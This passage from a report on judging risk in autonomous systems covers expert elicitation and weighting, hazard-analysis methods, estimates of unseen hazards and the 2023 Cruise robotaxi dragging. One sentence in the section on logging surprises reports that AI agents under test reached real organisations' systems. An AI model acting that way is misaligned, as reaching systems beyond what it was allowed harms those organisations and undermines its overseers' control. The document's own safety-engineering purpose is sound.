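(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

The panel is then only as informative as a smaller number of independent experts:

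n / [1 + (n − 1)r]

With ten experts and r = 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. Recruiting 90 more experts of the same kind would raise it only to 1.98, and no number of them would raise it above 2.

Correlated errors also make the experts agree more closely. If each expert's estimate is typically off by 10 percentage points, a panel of ten would look like this:

| Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent experts | Typical spread around the panel's average | Typical error of the average |
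|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 points | 3.2 points |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 7.1 points | 7.4 points |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.2 points | 9.5 points |

The panel in the last row agrees most closely, but its average is the least accurate. An assessor who ranked these panels by agreement would put them in the reverse order of their accuracy.

Nobody can measure r for a new weapon without a record of the experts' past errors, but an assessor can ask where their opinions came from. Two people who have flown the drone in different deserts may tell the assessor more than ten who have read the same report on the developer's simulations.

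Averaging experts' estimates helps most when the experts err in different directions. Suppose the true failure rate is 20 percent and two experts say 10 and 40. They are off by 15 points on average, but the average of their estimates is 25, which is off by only 5. If they say 5 and 10 instead, both are too low, and the average of their estimates is off by 12.5 points, the same as their average error. Averaging doesn't remove an error that all the experts share. Rae and Alexander (2017), in *Forecasts or fortune-telling*, conclude that averaging a pool of equally skilled experts is never worse on average than picking one at random, and is often much better.

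### An elicitation, step by step

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities. A force might use it to estimate how a drone will perform in dust when it can't run enough trials. The organisers first write a question that an observation could answer, such as how many wrong targets the drone would pick in 100 engagements, with the current software and visibility of 500 metres. "How likely is the drone to fail in dust?" would be too vague, because it defines neither failure nor dust. They ask for a number because a verbal answer such as "medium likelihood" would be ambiguous. They also test the question on one expert to check that it makes sense.

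The organisers then choose the panel. *Predicting the Validity of Expert Judgments in Assessing the Impact of Risk* (Brito and Dawson, 2020) repeats earlier advice to ignore status and look for people who regularly make this kind of judgement and learn from the results. For the drone, the organisers might choose a camera technician rather than a colonel.

In the procedure that Cooke and Goossens describe, the experts meet to discuss the issues and practise on about five questions with known answers. Each expert then answers the real questions separately, usually by giving three numbers that they think the true value has a 5, 50 and 95 percent chance of falling below. An expert who answers 4, 12 and 30 wrong targets is giving a 90 percent interval from 4 to 30. It works better to ask for the high and low values first, because people who begin with a best guess tend to stay too close to it.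 If an expert protests that nobody knows the answer, the interviewer explains that this uncertainty is the reason for asking, and that a very unsure expert should give a very wide interval. Experts start to tire after two hours.

The organisers now have to combine the answers, either with a formula or by asking the experts to settle on one together. In SHELF, a procedure from the University of Sheffield, the group first agrees on the lowest and highest plausible values. Each expert then privately specifies a distribution. The group looks at all the distributions on one chart, discusses why they differ, and agrees on one to represent its view. With either approach, the organisers should record each expert's first answer and the reasons for it, since assessors will need both to understand why the panel agreed.

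### Cooke's method of scoring experts

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method of eliciting expert judgment that does not aim for agreement. He and Goossens argue that people consult experts only about questions that science has not settled, so the experts will be uncertain and will typically disagree. Scientists come to agree through research, which an elicitation cannot replace. If discussion at a workshop leads five engineers to give the same rate of failures caused by dust, their agreement adds no new evidence about that rate.

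Cooke and Goossens distinguish three things that organisers might want instead. One is a census, which describes the range of opinion in a field. An American guide to earthquake hazards suggests that one dissenter on a panel of five might then deserve a weight of 1/100 rather than 1/5, if only one in a hundred people in the wider field share the view. Suppose four experts put a drone's failure rate at 3 percent and the fifth puts it at 60 percent. With equal weights the average is 14.4 percent, and with the dissenter at 1/100 it is about 3.6 percent. The smaller figure may describe the profession's opinion accurately, but it is far too low if the dissenter is right. Another is a political consensus, which gives equal weight to each group with an interest in the result.

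Cooke prefers "rational consensus", in which the parties agree in advance on a method for testing the experts and combining their judgments. They then accept the result as the group's answer, though they need not believe it personally. The method must include a test against facts, so each expert answers "seed" questions from their own field whose true answers the analyst knows or will later learn. For the drone, the seed questions could come from trials the experts have not seen.

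The first score measures calibration. The three numbers that an expert gives divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst counts the share of true answers in each range, sᵢ, and compares it with the stated probability, pᵢ:

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

N is the number of seed questions. The result is zero if the shares match the probabilities exactly, and it grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. Analysts take this probability from the chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom.

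Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. Two true answers fall below the expert's 90 percent interval, two fall above it, and six fall inside it, three on each side of the middle value. The formula gives 6.2, and the calibration score is about 0.10. Four misses are more than the one the expert should expect, but they could be bad luck. If the same proportions hold over 20 questions, the score falls to about 0.006.

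An expert could avoid misses by giving very wide intervals, so the second score, information, measures how concentrated the answers are. If a quantity lies between 0 and 100 and the analyst treats every value in that range as equally likely beforehand, an expert who answers 10, 20 and 30 scores about 1.19, while one who answers 5, 40 and 90 scores about 0.03.

Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration times information, and experts whose calibration is below a cutoff get no weight. In practice, calibration affects the weight much more than information does, because it can vary by a factor of thousands. An expert who scores 0.5 for calibration and 1 for information gets 40 times the weight of one who scores 0.005 and 2.5. In the long run, experts get the most weight by stating what they believe.

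Cooke and Goossens report on 45 expert panels on subjects from volcanoes to crane accidents. In 27 of them, the weighted combination scored better than both a plain average and the best single expert. In another 15, the method gave one expert all the weight. The plain average scored best in one. It was usually only slightly less well calibrated than the weighted combination, but much vaguer.

Averaging failed for one panel of eight experts who estimated how fast particles settle out of the air. Of the 14 true answers, 13 were above the median of the experts' plain average. If each answer had been equally likely to fall above or below that median, a result this lopsided would have had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance. The weighted combination scored 0.52 for calibration, compared with 0.001 for the plain average, by relying entirely on one expert, whom a vote would have overruled.

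These results somewhat overstate how well the method works, because the same questions were used to set the weights and to measure success. Rae and Alexander also describe a long dispute over whether seed questions test the right thing. Bolger and Rowe argued that an expert may do well on them through skill with probabilities rather than knowledge of the subject. Cooke replied that the weights are meant to reward calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration won't carry over to the real questions. Rae and Alexander find no evidence that complicated ways of combining experts' judgements generally beat simple averages, and cite a review of 20 years of research that often favoured the simple average.

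The choice of seed questions matters. In an early study of space debris, analysts asked how many tracked pieces had entered orbit in particular years. The experts assumed steady growth, but the true numbers varied erratically from year to year, so the questions tested knowledge that the experts didn't have. A force that can't find relevant seed questions can't use Cooke's method. It can still ask the experts for their reasons, but it has no measurements to justify trusting one expert over another.

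### Underwater vehicles beneath polar ice

Few autonomous underwater vehicles have gone beneath an ice shelf, and nobody can communicate with one while it is there. Assessing the risk therefore depends on subjective judgement as much as on hard statistics, according to Brito, Griffiths and Challenor (2010) in *Risk Analysis for Autonomous Underwater Vehicle Operations in Extreme Environments*.

Britain's National Oceanography Centre lost a vehicle under Antarctic ice in 2005 and planned to send another, Autosub3, beneath the Pine Island Glacier in January 2009. *Results of Expert Judgments on the Faults and Risks with Autosub3* (Brito and Griffiths, 2009) describes how eight outside experts estimated the probability that each of 63 faults from earlier missions would lead to the loss of the vehicle in open water, in coastal water, under sea ice and under an ice shelf.

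The experts differed greatly. Each expert's average probability fell between 0.002 and 0.072 for open water, and between 0.07 and 0.39 for an ice shelf. Some experts tended to give low probabilities and others high ones, so Brito and Griffiths built an optimistic model and a pessimistic one rather than combine all the judgments in one. For the smallest set of missions that the scientists wanted, the optimistic model put the risk of losing the vehicle at 26 percent and the pessimistic one at 56 percent, both above the 10 percent that the centre's director would accept.

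Both figures were far above the limit, so the disagreement did not affect the decision. The engineers redesigned a part that had flooded. They also planned to monitor the vehicle at the start of each mission before committing it to the ice, since much of the risk came early. In the optimistic model, the chance of survival fell by about 10 percentage points over the first 30 kilometres, but by only 2 over the next 70. The engineers calculated that 28 kilometres of monitoring would bring the smallest set of missions within the limit.

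Autosub3 travelled 510 kilometres under the ice shelf and came back, although it hit the ice on one mission and damaged its nose. Three of the centre's own experts judged that such a collision had a 58 percent chance of causing a loss. With this judgment included, the model gave a risk of 9 percent for two further missions. The director approved them and both succeeded.

That success is only weak evidence that the 9 percent figure was right. Missions with a 40 percent risk would also have succeeded 60 percent of the time. An assessor who initially thought the true risk was equally likely to be 9 or 40 percent should be only about 60 percent sure of the lower figure after the success.

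Brito and Dawson had more outcomes to work with. They studied the ISE Explorer, another vehicle for surveys under Arctic ice. Five of its most experienced users and developers met in Canada in January 2010, judged the faults seen so far, and agreed on a single probability that each planned repair would work. The risk model then used

P(loss | fault, repair) = P(loss | fault) × (1 − P(repair works))

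If a fault has a 20 percent chance of sinking the vehicle and a repair has a 90 percent chance of working, the remaining risk is 2 percent. For one 336-kilometre mission, the expected repairs reduced the estimated risk of loss by 24 percent, which could decide whether a mission goes ahead.

Brito and Dawson compared these figures with what happened on 20 later missions by two identical vehicles. Of the 45 faults in their data, five came back. The experts had given 15 of the repairs a 50 percent chance or less of working, and all five recurring faults were among those 15. If the experts' figures had been unrelated to the outcomes, the chance of this would have been about one in 400. That somewhat overstates the evidence, because two of the five faults always came back together and may have been one problem.

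The experts' figures still left out something important. Brito and Dawson tried several other factors, including whether engineers had understood the fault and whether they had tested the repair. Only the effort spent on the repair improved the predictions alongside the experts' probability. The experts had given ten of the repairs exactly a 50 percent chance. The three that failed had effort scores of 1, 1 and 2, while the seven that held had scores from 4 to 40. In the final model, leaving out its noise term, the log-odds that a fault stays away on a given mission are

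6.67 × P(repair works) + 0.865 × effort

For a repair with a 50 percent chance and an effort of 1, this implies about a 26 percent chance that the fault returns within 20 missions. With an effort of 4, the chance of a return falls to about 2 percent.

Part of the explanation seems to be that the experts judged how well repairs would work, but the project never made some of those repairs. For three of the five faults that returned, the data show neither the planned repair nor a substitute. The experts also reported the effort in July 2011, after the missions, when they knew which faults had returned. To predict failures from effort, an assessor would have to ask about it beforehand, for instance by checking how many hours the project has set aside for each repair.

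Brito and Dawson conclude that the experts tended to underestimate the risks, and suggest overconfidence as a reason. But the experts' probabilities imply that about 13 of the 45 repairs would fail, and only five faults recurred, which suggests that the experts overestimated the risks. This comparison is not conclusive, because a fault might not recur in 20 missions by chance, even if the repair failed. The experts' ranking of the repairs seems more trustworthy than their exact probabilities.

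### Experience is not the same as expertise

*Do experts agree when assessing risks?* reports two studies at a large European airline. In the first, researchers used software to weight the judgements of 14 experienced pilots and found that only four could be reliably used as experts. In the second, ten accident investigators judged the worst outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk for each of 12 real events. Their agreement was low to moderate.

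Counting votes would not have revealed the first problem. On a panel of those 14 pilots, 11 votes would pass Goerlandt and Reniers' 75 percent threshold for a strong judgement, even though ten of the 11 could come from pilots whose judgement was not reliable. The second study measured only agreement, so it doesn't show which investigators were right. Some must have been wrong, because they disagreed, and an airline that asked only one of them would not have known about the disagreement.

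Rae and Alexander think that experts' judgements of risk deserve special standing only for well-understood local causes. They consider three advantages that an expert might have. Experts might know facts that others don't, but rare accidents provide too few past cases to learn much from. They might be good at forecasting in general, but only a track record can show this, and nobody builds one by predicting events that almost never happen. The third advantage, which Rae and Alexander find plausible, is understanding how a particular thing works. For example, an engineer can calculate how a loaded beam will bend or how a fire will spread. This advantage is greatest where a few physical laws from one field determine the result, and smallest where nobody is sure what to include in the calculation.

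A radio engineer's view of how a jammer of a given power affects a drone's receiver would deserve extra weight, but not the same engineer's view of how often the enemy will use jammers or whether villagers will stay indoors at night. A single estimate of the risk to civilians combines all three judgments, so a panel's agreement on that estimate doesn't show which parts the experts understood. Assessors can ask about each part separately, although Rae and Alexander warn that dividing up a problem can introduce new mistakes.

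The evidence for their sceptical view has gaps. Wright and colleagues reviewed nine studies that compared experts with the public and found little evidence that the experts judged risk more accurately. But such studies are hard to do well. Rae and Alexander note that a group of earlier studies measured only whether experts and others gave different answers, not whose answers were more accurate. So researchers have mostly failed to show that experts are better at judging rare risks, which is weaker than showing that they aren't.

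### Forecasts of AI progress

Panels that forecast AI progress also lack feedback on their largest questions. For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting competitions) when artificial general intelligence would arrive. It defined this as AI that is better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming that this happens before 2100, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047.

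The two medians are close, but nobody can check their accuracy yet. Both groups can read the same published results, so their errors are probably correlated. A median also doesn't show how much the members of a group agree. A group would have a median of 2050 if everyone said 2050, or if one person said 2050 and the rest were split evenly between dates around 2030 and dates around 2070.

Benchmark forecasts can be checked sooner, and the panel's have been poor. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute said that recent benchmark performance suggests the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. If most of the panel errs in the same direction, adding more experts of the same kind won't correct the error. These poor forecasts don't show that 2050 is too late, because a system can improve faster on benchmarks than at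 office work. But they are a reason not to rely on such a panel when it agrees that AI agents won't be able to do something dangerous for several years. An assessor who relied on that agreement might leave the danger out of the analysis.

### What disagreement should do to the grade

Rae and Alexander observe that the spread of opinion among independent experts sets a minimum for the uncertainty in an estimate. If the experts' figures run from 3 to 60 percent, an assessor can't claim to know the answer to within 5 points. Agreement doesn't show that the uncertainty is small, because the experts may share an error. So disagreement alone can justify lowering a grade, but agreement should raise one only if the experts had separate evidence and had seen some of their past judgments proved right or wrong.

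Before lowering the grade, assessors should find out why the experts disagree. Some may have read the question differently, perhaps by counting an aborted attack as a failure. The organisers can then reword the question and ask again. If one expert has seen test results that the others haven't, the organisers can share them. If the experts still disagree because they have different theories of how the drone's camera works in dust, the knowledge is weak in Flage and Aven's sense. An experiment whose results would differ depending on which theory is right is then more useful than further discussion.

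Assessors should also work out how each view would affect the decision. The Autosub3 experts disagreed widely, but the optimists' and pessimists' models both supported taking more precautions. Assessors could still give a weak grade and note that the disagreement did not affect that decision. If the director had been willing to accept a 40 percent risk, the two models would have led to opposite decisions, and he would have needed to know that first.

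Forcing experts to agree can hide all of this. The ISE Explorer's experts agreed on one figure for each repair, so nobody can now check whether the faults that returned were the ones they had disagreed about. The ten figures of exactly 50 percent are especially hard to interpret. All five experts might have thought the chances were even, three might have been confident in the repair and two sure it would fail, or the group might have had no idea.

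Discussion can still improve the estimates, because experts can correct each other's mistakes and share what they know. It works best on problems where people recognise the right answer once somebody says it. Estimating risk is rarely like that, so the group may follow its most confident member. Rae and Alexander recommend that groups share information rather than just estimates, make sure that minority views are heard, and let people revise their answers privately.

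In the panel described earlier, four experts say 3 percent and one says 60. If the dissenter explains that grit scratches the camera cover after about 20 flights, the other four may raise their estimates to 30 percent. The panel then agrees more closely than before, for a reason anyone can check by looking at a cover. If the dissenter instead gives in without learning anything new, the panel agrees perfectly on 3 percent, and the commander never hears about the grit. Assessors can tell these cases apart only if they have the estimates from before and after the discussion and the reason for each change.

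## Looking for behaviour nobody expected

Aven's fifth criterion concerns the search for unexpected behaviour, meaning behaviour that the risk analysts did not list or judged too unlikely to matter. Experts can estimate how often a known failure will happen, such as a drone losing its radio link, but they can't be asked about a failure that nobody has thought of. An assessor can still judge how hard a team has searched for such failures, and how often the system surprises people afterwards.

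### Unknown to everyone, known to somebody, or dismissed

Aven distinguishes surprises by who could have foreseen them. In the hardest case, nobody anywhere knows that the behaviour is possible, so interviews and old accident reports won't reveal it. The team can instead run experiments in unusual conditions, or limit the harm the system could do, whatever the cause.

In other cases, someone outside the risk analysis team already knows about the behaviour. The technicians who charge a drone's batteries may have noticed that the gauge reads too high on old ones, while the analysts have only used new ones. Asking the technicians takes much less effort than flying 300 missions to see whether a battery runs out early.

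Sometimes the team thought of the behaviour but dismissed it as too unlikely. Suppose a drone would hit a power line only if its camera and laser scanner both missed it. If each sensor misses a line once in 1,000 approaches, the team might multiply the two rates and put the chance of a collision at one in a million. But if fog causes most of the misses, the sensors will tend to fail together, and the true chance could be close to one in 1,000.

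People argue about which of these happened after accidents such as a Patriot missile battery shooting down a friendly aircraft or a robotaxi injuring a pedestrian. An operator who calls an event unforeseeable is also denying that anyone should have looked for it.

### Two searches of the same drone

A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. One method is a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, which chemical engineers developed for pipes and valves. The team takes one part of the design at a time, states what the designers intended, and combines that intention with a list of guidewords. For a drone that lands by itself when it detects a serious fault, such as a failing battery, one intention is that a sensor sends the height above ground to the flight computer ten times a second.

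| Guideword | Deviation | What could follow |
|---|---|---|
| No | The readings stop | The computer keeps using the last height and flies the drone into the ground |
| More | The reading is too high | The drone is still descending fast when it lands |
| Less | The reading is too low | The computer cuts the motors in mid-air |
| Late | The reading is half a second old | At 3 metres per second, the drone is 1.5 metres lower than the reading |
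| Other than | The sensor measures something other than the ground | The drone treats a treetop as a place to land |

For each deviation, the team records possible causes, the consequences, any existing safeguards and who will deal with the problem. The guidewords make people consider every connection in the design, including the dull ones. But the search starts with departures from the design, and the drone can cause harm without departing from it. For example, it might land as intended and hit somebody lying in long grass. A HAZOP team could find this by applying "other than" to the landing site, if the site is on its list of parts.

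System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the harm instead. The team states what it wants to prevent, such as an injury, and which situations could lead to it, such as the drone descending onto people. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls what. Here the flight computer controls the motors, using readings from the camera and the height sensor, and an operator can override it. The team takes each command in the diagram and considers four ways in which it could be dangerous. For the command to land, these might be:

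- The computer doesn't give the command, and the drone flies on over a town until the battery dies.
- The computer gives it while there are people below.
- The computer gives it too late, after the drone has passed the only clear field.
- The computer ends the landing too soon and cuts the motors two metres up.

The team then works out how each of these could happen. The computer might order a landing on top of people because the camera software recognises people who are standing but not people who are lying down, even though every part is working as designed. The team could require the drone to land only where it has confirmed the ground is clear, but they would also have to decide what the drone should do if the battery is failing and no clear ground is in sight.

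Analysts need to ask extra questions about learned software. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) proposes a set of questions for the points where an AI system passes information to a person. Analysts ask how much the output varies when the input is the same, how much it changes when the input changes slightly, and whether performance falls off gradually at the edge of the operating domain. They also ask whether people might ignore the output or use it for something the designers did not intend.

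Larwood and colleagues use the example of an invented AI system that recommends a landing order to air traffic controllers. If small changes in the data keep reshuffling the order, a busy controller can't follow it. The controller might then stop reading the recommendations, or accept them without understanding them. The researchers don't claim their questions are exhaustive, and an invented example can't show whether the questions reveal hazards that other methods miss.

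Another approach is to attack the finished analysis. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) recommend this for a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Reviewers look for "defeaters", or reasons to doubt a claim. If the claim is that the drone never lands on people, a video of it landing on a dummy in the grass would contradict the claim, and the discovery that testers had used only standing dummies would weaken the evidence for it. Reviewers can also write a counter-case, which argues that the system is unsafe. This gives somebody the job of finding problems, which the people who wrote the original argument may be reluctant to do.

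### What different searches find

Two careful searches of the same system can find very different risks. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (2014), Potts and colleagues compared two methods at a clinic for patients taking anti-clotting drugs. A workshop that used structured "what if" questions listed 61 risks. Another, which considered how each step of the clinic's work could fail, listed 72. Each workshop missed more than half of the risks on the other's list. Neither list overlapped much with the risks found through staff interviews and investigations of past incidents.

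Other comparisons have found less difference between methods. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (2019), Sulaman and colleagues applied STPA and FMEA, an older method in which engineers list how each component could fail, to a car's collision-avoidance system and got similar results. Who takes part and what they count as part of the system may matter more than the method. Potts and colleagues found that how each workshop defined its scope considerably influenced what it produced.

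Teams can also list the same scenario and disagree about whether it matters. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen et al., 2002) describes a European project in which seven teams analysed the same ammonia storage plant. Some teams ranked accident scenarios using probabilities and others used consequences alone, and the two approaches could lead to completely different conclusions. The teams also gave very different frequencies for the same scenarios.

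None of these studies involved an autonomous system that had learned its behaviour, so the figures may not apply to such a system. The studies still suggest that a force with money for two searches should use two teams with different backgrounds and keep them apart until both have finished. The force can then combine the teams' lists and use the overlap to estimate roughly how much both teams missed.

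### Known and unknown scenarios on the road

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers harm from a car that is working as built. According to *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), the standard deals with "functional insufficiencies", which arise because the requirements are incomplete or the technology has limits. An insufficiency leads to dangerous behaviour only in particular circumstances, known as triggering conditions. For example, a car's camera software may have the insufficiency that it can't recognise people lying down, and somebody lying in the road is then a triggering condition. An annex to the standard illustrates how to look for triggering conditions with STPA, and *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024) describes a trial of this on an autonomous vehicle.

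The standard sorts driving scenarios into four groups:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Developers keep these scenarios safe when they change the car | Developers evaluate each one and change or restrict the car until the risk is acceptable |
| **Unknown** | These do no harm, but nobody has checked them | Developers search for these and try to show that the remaining risk is low |

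When developers find a new unsafe scenario during validation, it moves from unknown to known, as *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) explains. But a growing list of known scenarios does not prove that the unknown risk is small. *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024) points out that the size of each group of scenarios represents how many it contains, not their risk. Suppose a team discovers 500 unsafe scenarios that each occur once in a billion miles, and misses one that occurs once in a million. The missed scenario will occur twice as often as the 500 combined.

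The standard also doesn't tell developers how to measure the number of unsafe scenarios or how often they occur. Instead, it suggests 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk, according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023). Developers have to support a claim of low risk from unknown scenarios with statistical testing, which has the usual limits on what a series of trials without failures can show.

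"Known" here means known to the developers. A scenario counts as unknown if they haven't identified it, even if engineers at another company have. A scenario that the team wrongly judged harmless is classed as "known and safe", so nobody has much reason to look at it again. The standard partly addresses this by requiring monitoring after release. For example, developers have to check whether their original estimate of the remaining risk was accurate, according to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025). They then feed any new problems back into the analysis.

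### Estimating what is missing

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Assessors can do the same with hazards. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards and another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. Together they have found 36. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60 percent. If it also found 60 percent of all the hazards that exist, the total is

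30 × 24 / 18 = 40

so about four hazards are still missing.

This assumes that the second team is just as likely to find a hazard that the first team missed as one that it found. That is probably untrue of teams with the same training. Suppose there are 60 hazards, 40 ordinary ones and 20 so strange that neither team could think of them. If the teams independently find 75 and 60 percent of the ordinary hazards, they will on average list 30 and 24, with 18 in common. The formula still gives 40, although 24 hazards are missing instead of four. For teams that think alike, the estimate is best read as a minimum.

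The estimate is too high if the teams looked in different places. The two workshops at the clinic could have shared at most about 30 risks. With an overlap of 30, the formula gives about 146 risks, while the two lists contain 103. Part of that gap may be there only because the workshops defined their scope differently.

An assessor also has to decide whether two descriptions refer to the same hazard. If the assessor concludes that three of the 18 shared hazards are really pairs of different hazards, the overlap falls to 15, the estimated total rises to 48, and the number missing rises from four to nine. The estimate doesn't show how dangerous the missing hazards are.

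Test flights provide another kind of estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and credited to Alan Turing. The team counts the types of unexpected event that have occurred exactly once. If there are eight such types in 10,000 hours, the estimated rate at which new types appear is

8 / 10,000 = 0.0008 an hour

If the team had stopped a little earlier, it might well have missed some of those eight, so it has probably missed others like them. To see why the formula works, suppose a type of event occurs λ times an hour on average. The probability of seeing it exactly once in T hours is λT × e^(−λT), and the probability of not seeing it at all is e^(−λT). If it is still unseen, it will appear at a rate of λ, so its expected contribution to the rate of new types is λ × e^(−λT), which is the probability of seeing it exactly once, divided by T. Adding up these contributions shows that the expected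 rate of new types is the expected number of types seen exactly once, divided by T.

At a rate of 0.0008 new types of event an hour, the team should expect about 0.8 new types in the next 1,000 hours, which means a 55 percent chance of at least one. Events that keep recurring don't affect the estimate, so a drone that has had the same three faults 200 times and eight other events once each has the same estimate as one that has had only the eight.

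The method assumes that events occur independently at steady rates and that future flights will be like past ones, so an estimate from test-range flights may be far too low for wartime. The estimate also depends on how people sort the events into types. If somebody files all eight under "landed in the wrong place", no type has occurred only once and the estimate falls to zero. Even with careful sorting, an estimate of zero is too optimistic, because the 3/n bound still allows for an unseen type of event that occurs about once every 3,300 hours.

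### Counting surprises after release

Fixing each surprise as it appears makes some systems much safer but barely helps others. Suppose two drones each have a surprise every 1,000 hours on average. The first has ten types of surprise, each occurring once in 10,000 hours. The second has 10,000 types, each occurring once in 10 million hours. If engineers permanently fix each type the first time they see it, 20,000 hours of flying will cut the first drone's rate of surprises by about 86 percent and the second's by only 0.2 percent. Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University warned of this problem for driverless cars in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018). Operators can detect the problem by checking whether new types of surprise still appear as often as they did a year ago.

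UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, lets operators connect such records to the safety case by attaching safety performance indicators to its claims. Each indicator is a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold casts doubt on the claim even if nobody has been hurt. For example, a safety case might claim that a drone's radio link fails in no more than 2 percent of flights. If the link fails in six of the next 100, the operators should investigate, because a link that met the claim would have only about a 1.5 percent chance of failing that often. Other indicators could track how often the camera software loses track of a person who is still in view, or how close the drone comes to people when it lands.

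Indicators cover only what somebody has decided to measure, so operators also need a log of events that don't match anything in the hazard analysis. The log should include harmless events, because a drone that lands in an empty playground could have landed there when it was full of children. It should also include surprises during testing. In 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that AI agents under test had reached real organisations' systems.

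The team should reopen the hazard analysis the first time a new type of event occurs that could cause serious harm. It should also do so when an important assumption fails, the software or operating domain changes, or a similar system elsewhere behaves unexpectedly. For minor events, the team can reopen the analysis only when new types appear faster than a set limit. If it expects 0.8 new types in 1,000 hours and sees three, its estimate was probably too low, because the chance of seeing three or more would be only about 5 percent if the estimate were right.

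Robotaxis in San Francisco behaved in unexpected but harmless ways in 2022. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Proceedings of the 3rd International Workshop on Autonomous Systems Safety*, describe how more than half a dozen stopped in the middle of a street in June and blocked traffic for a couple of hours. In September another stopped on streetcar tracks and held up 140 passengers for seven minutes. The cars were inside their permitted operating domain both times. Thieme and colleagues concluded that simply stopping is not always the safest response, and suggested that the cars in June might have caused less disruption by driving to a parking space first. In October 2023, however, a robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian by trying to get out of the way of traffic.

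### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was waiting at a red light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. Cruise (2024) later gave a Californian regulator two investigations of what followed, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering firm Exponent. After the light turned green, a woman started to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked through the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 22 miles an hour and threw her in front of the Cruise car, which hit her 2.9 seconds later at almost 19. The Cruise car stopped with her underneath, but less than a tenth of a second later it set off again to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

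Cruise had anticipated collisions with pedestrians. The car's software chose a response according to what the car had hit, which part of the car was struck, and how severe the collision seemed. It treated anything that wasn't a vehicle or another large object as a possible person. It should have classed this collision as frontal and made an emergency stop, but it classed it as a side impact, for which the response was to pull over into the outermost lane.

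The software worked out where the impact was from the position it had tracked for the object just before the collision. But the woman was so close to the front of the car that its laser sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane. Even after misjudging where the impact was, the car should have had no reason to move, because it was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was mislabelled on the map.

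Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. In ISO 21448 terms, the car had a functional insufficiency. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes the triggering condition as a collision with a pedestrian "positioned low on the ground" in the car's path.

Pulling over was safe only if tracking before the impact showed where the person was afterwards, and it didn't. Engineers could have questioned that assumption without imagining the Nissan. In an STPA, "pull over" is one of the car's commands, and it is obviously dangerous when somebody is under the car. A pedestrian could also end up there by tripping. This is easier to see in hindsight, and neither investigation examined Cruise's safety processes, so they don't show whether its hazard analysis had included the possibility.

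In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) reports that Cruise staff used the words "unrealistic" and "insane hypothetical" when discussing whether the car could have tracked a pedestrian through such an impact. He argues that developers' opinions about which scenarios are reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. In his view, a car that has been in a collision should not move until it is clear where everyone nearby is, including anyone underneath. He thinks a short wait for a remote operator would have been justified. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over.

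Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have encouraged Cruise to make its cars move. That is plausible, but the recall covers software going back to October 2021, so the pullover behaviour may predate the 2022 incidents.

The software had also missed an earlier warning. About two seconds before the Nissan hit the woman, the car's predictions were consistent with a collision between them. But the software checked only whether either of them would enter the car's path, not whether they would hit each other. Exponent says that the Cruise car might have been unable to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its calculation that braking 0.78 seconds before impact would have been enough, because the Nissan hit her 2.1 seconds before that point. Exponent is more convincing when it says that a human driver would probably have hit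 her too, since people typically take two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night. It also says that an attentive driver would not have driven on after the impact without checking.

A more general safeguard ended the dragging. The woman's body resisted the car's movement and one wheel spun. The software detected that the wheels were turning by different amounts, entered a restricted mode and stopped the car, although it had not recognised that anyone was underneath. Koopman says the car might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A safeguard that responds to abnormal movement can work even when nobody has listed the cause.

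News of the dragging spread slowly through Cruise. A contractor at the scene saw blood two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped, and one of the remote operators had seen the car pulling over. Cruise still rated the accident as minor at first, and most of the staff dealing with it learned of the dragging from an engineer's message at 3:45 the next morning. Cruise then left the dragging out of its first report to the federal road safety agency. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. A log of surprises would not have helped much unless the contractors' observations had reached the people keeping it.

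Cruise spent about three weeks going through driving records and running simulations to find out how often the failure could recur. It estimated that a collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. It then changed the software so that the car would have stayed still in the October collision, and recalled all 950 copies of the old version. Before this, Cruise had kept its cars on the road, and its chief executive had called the accident an "extremely rare event".

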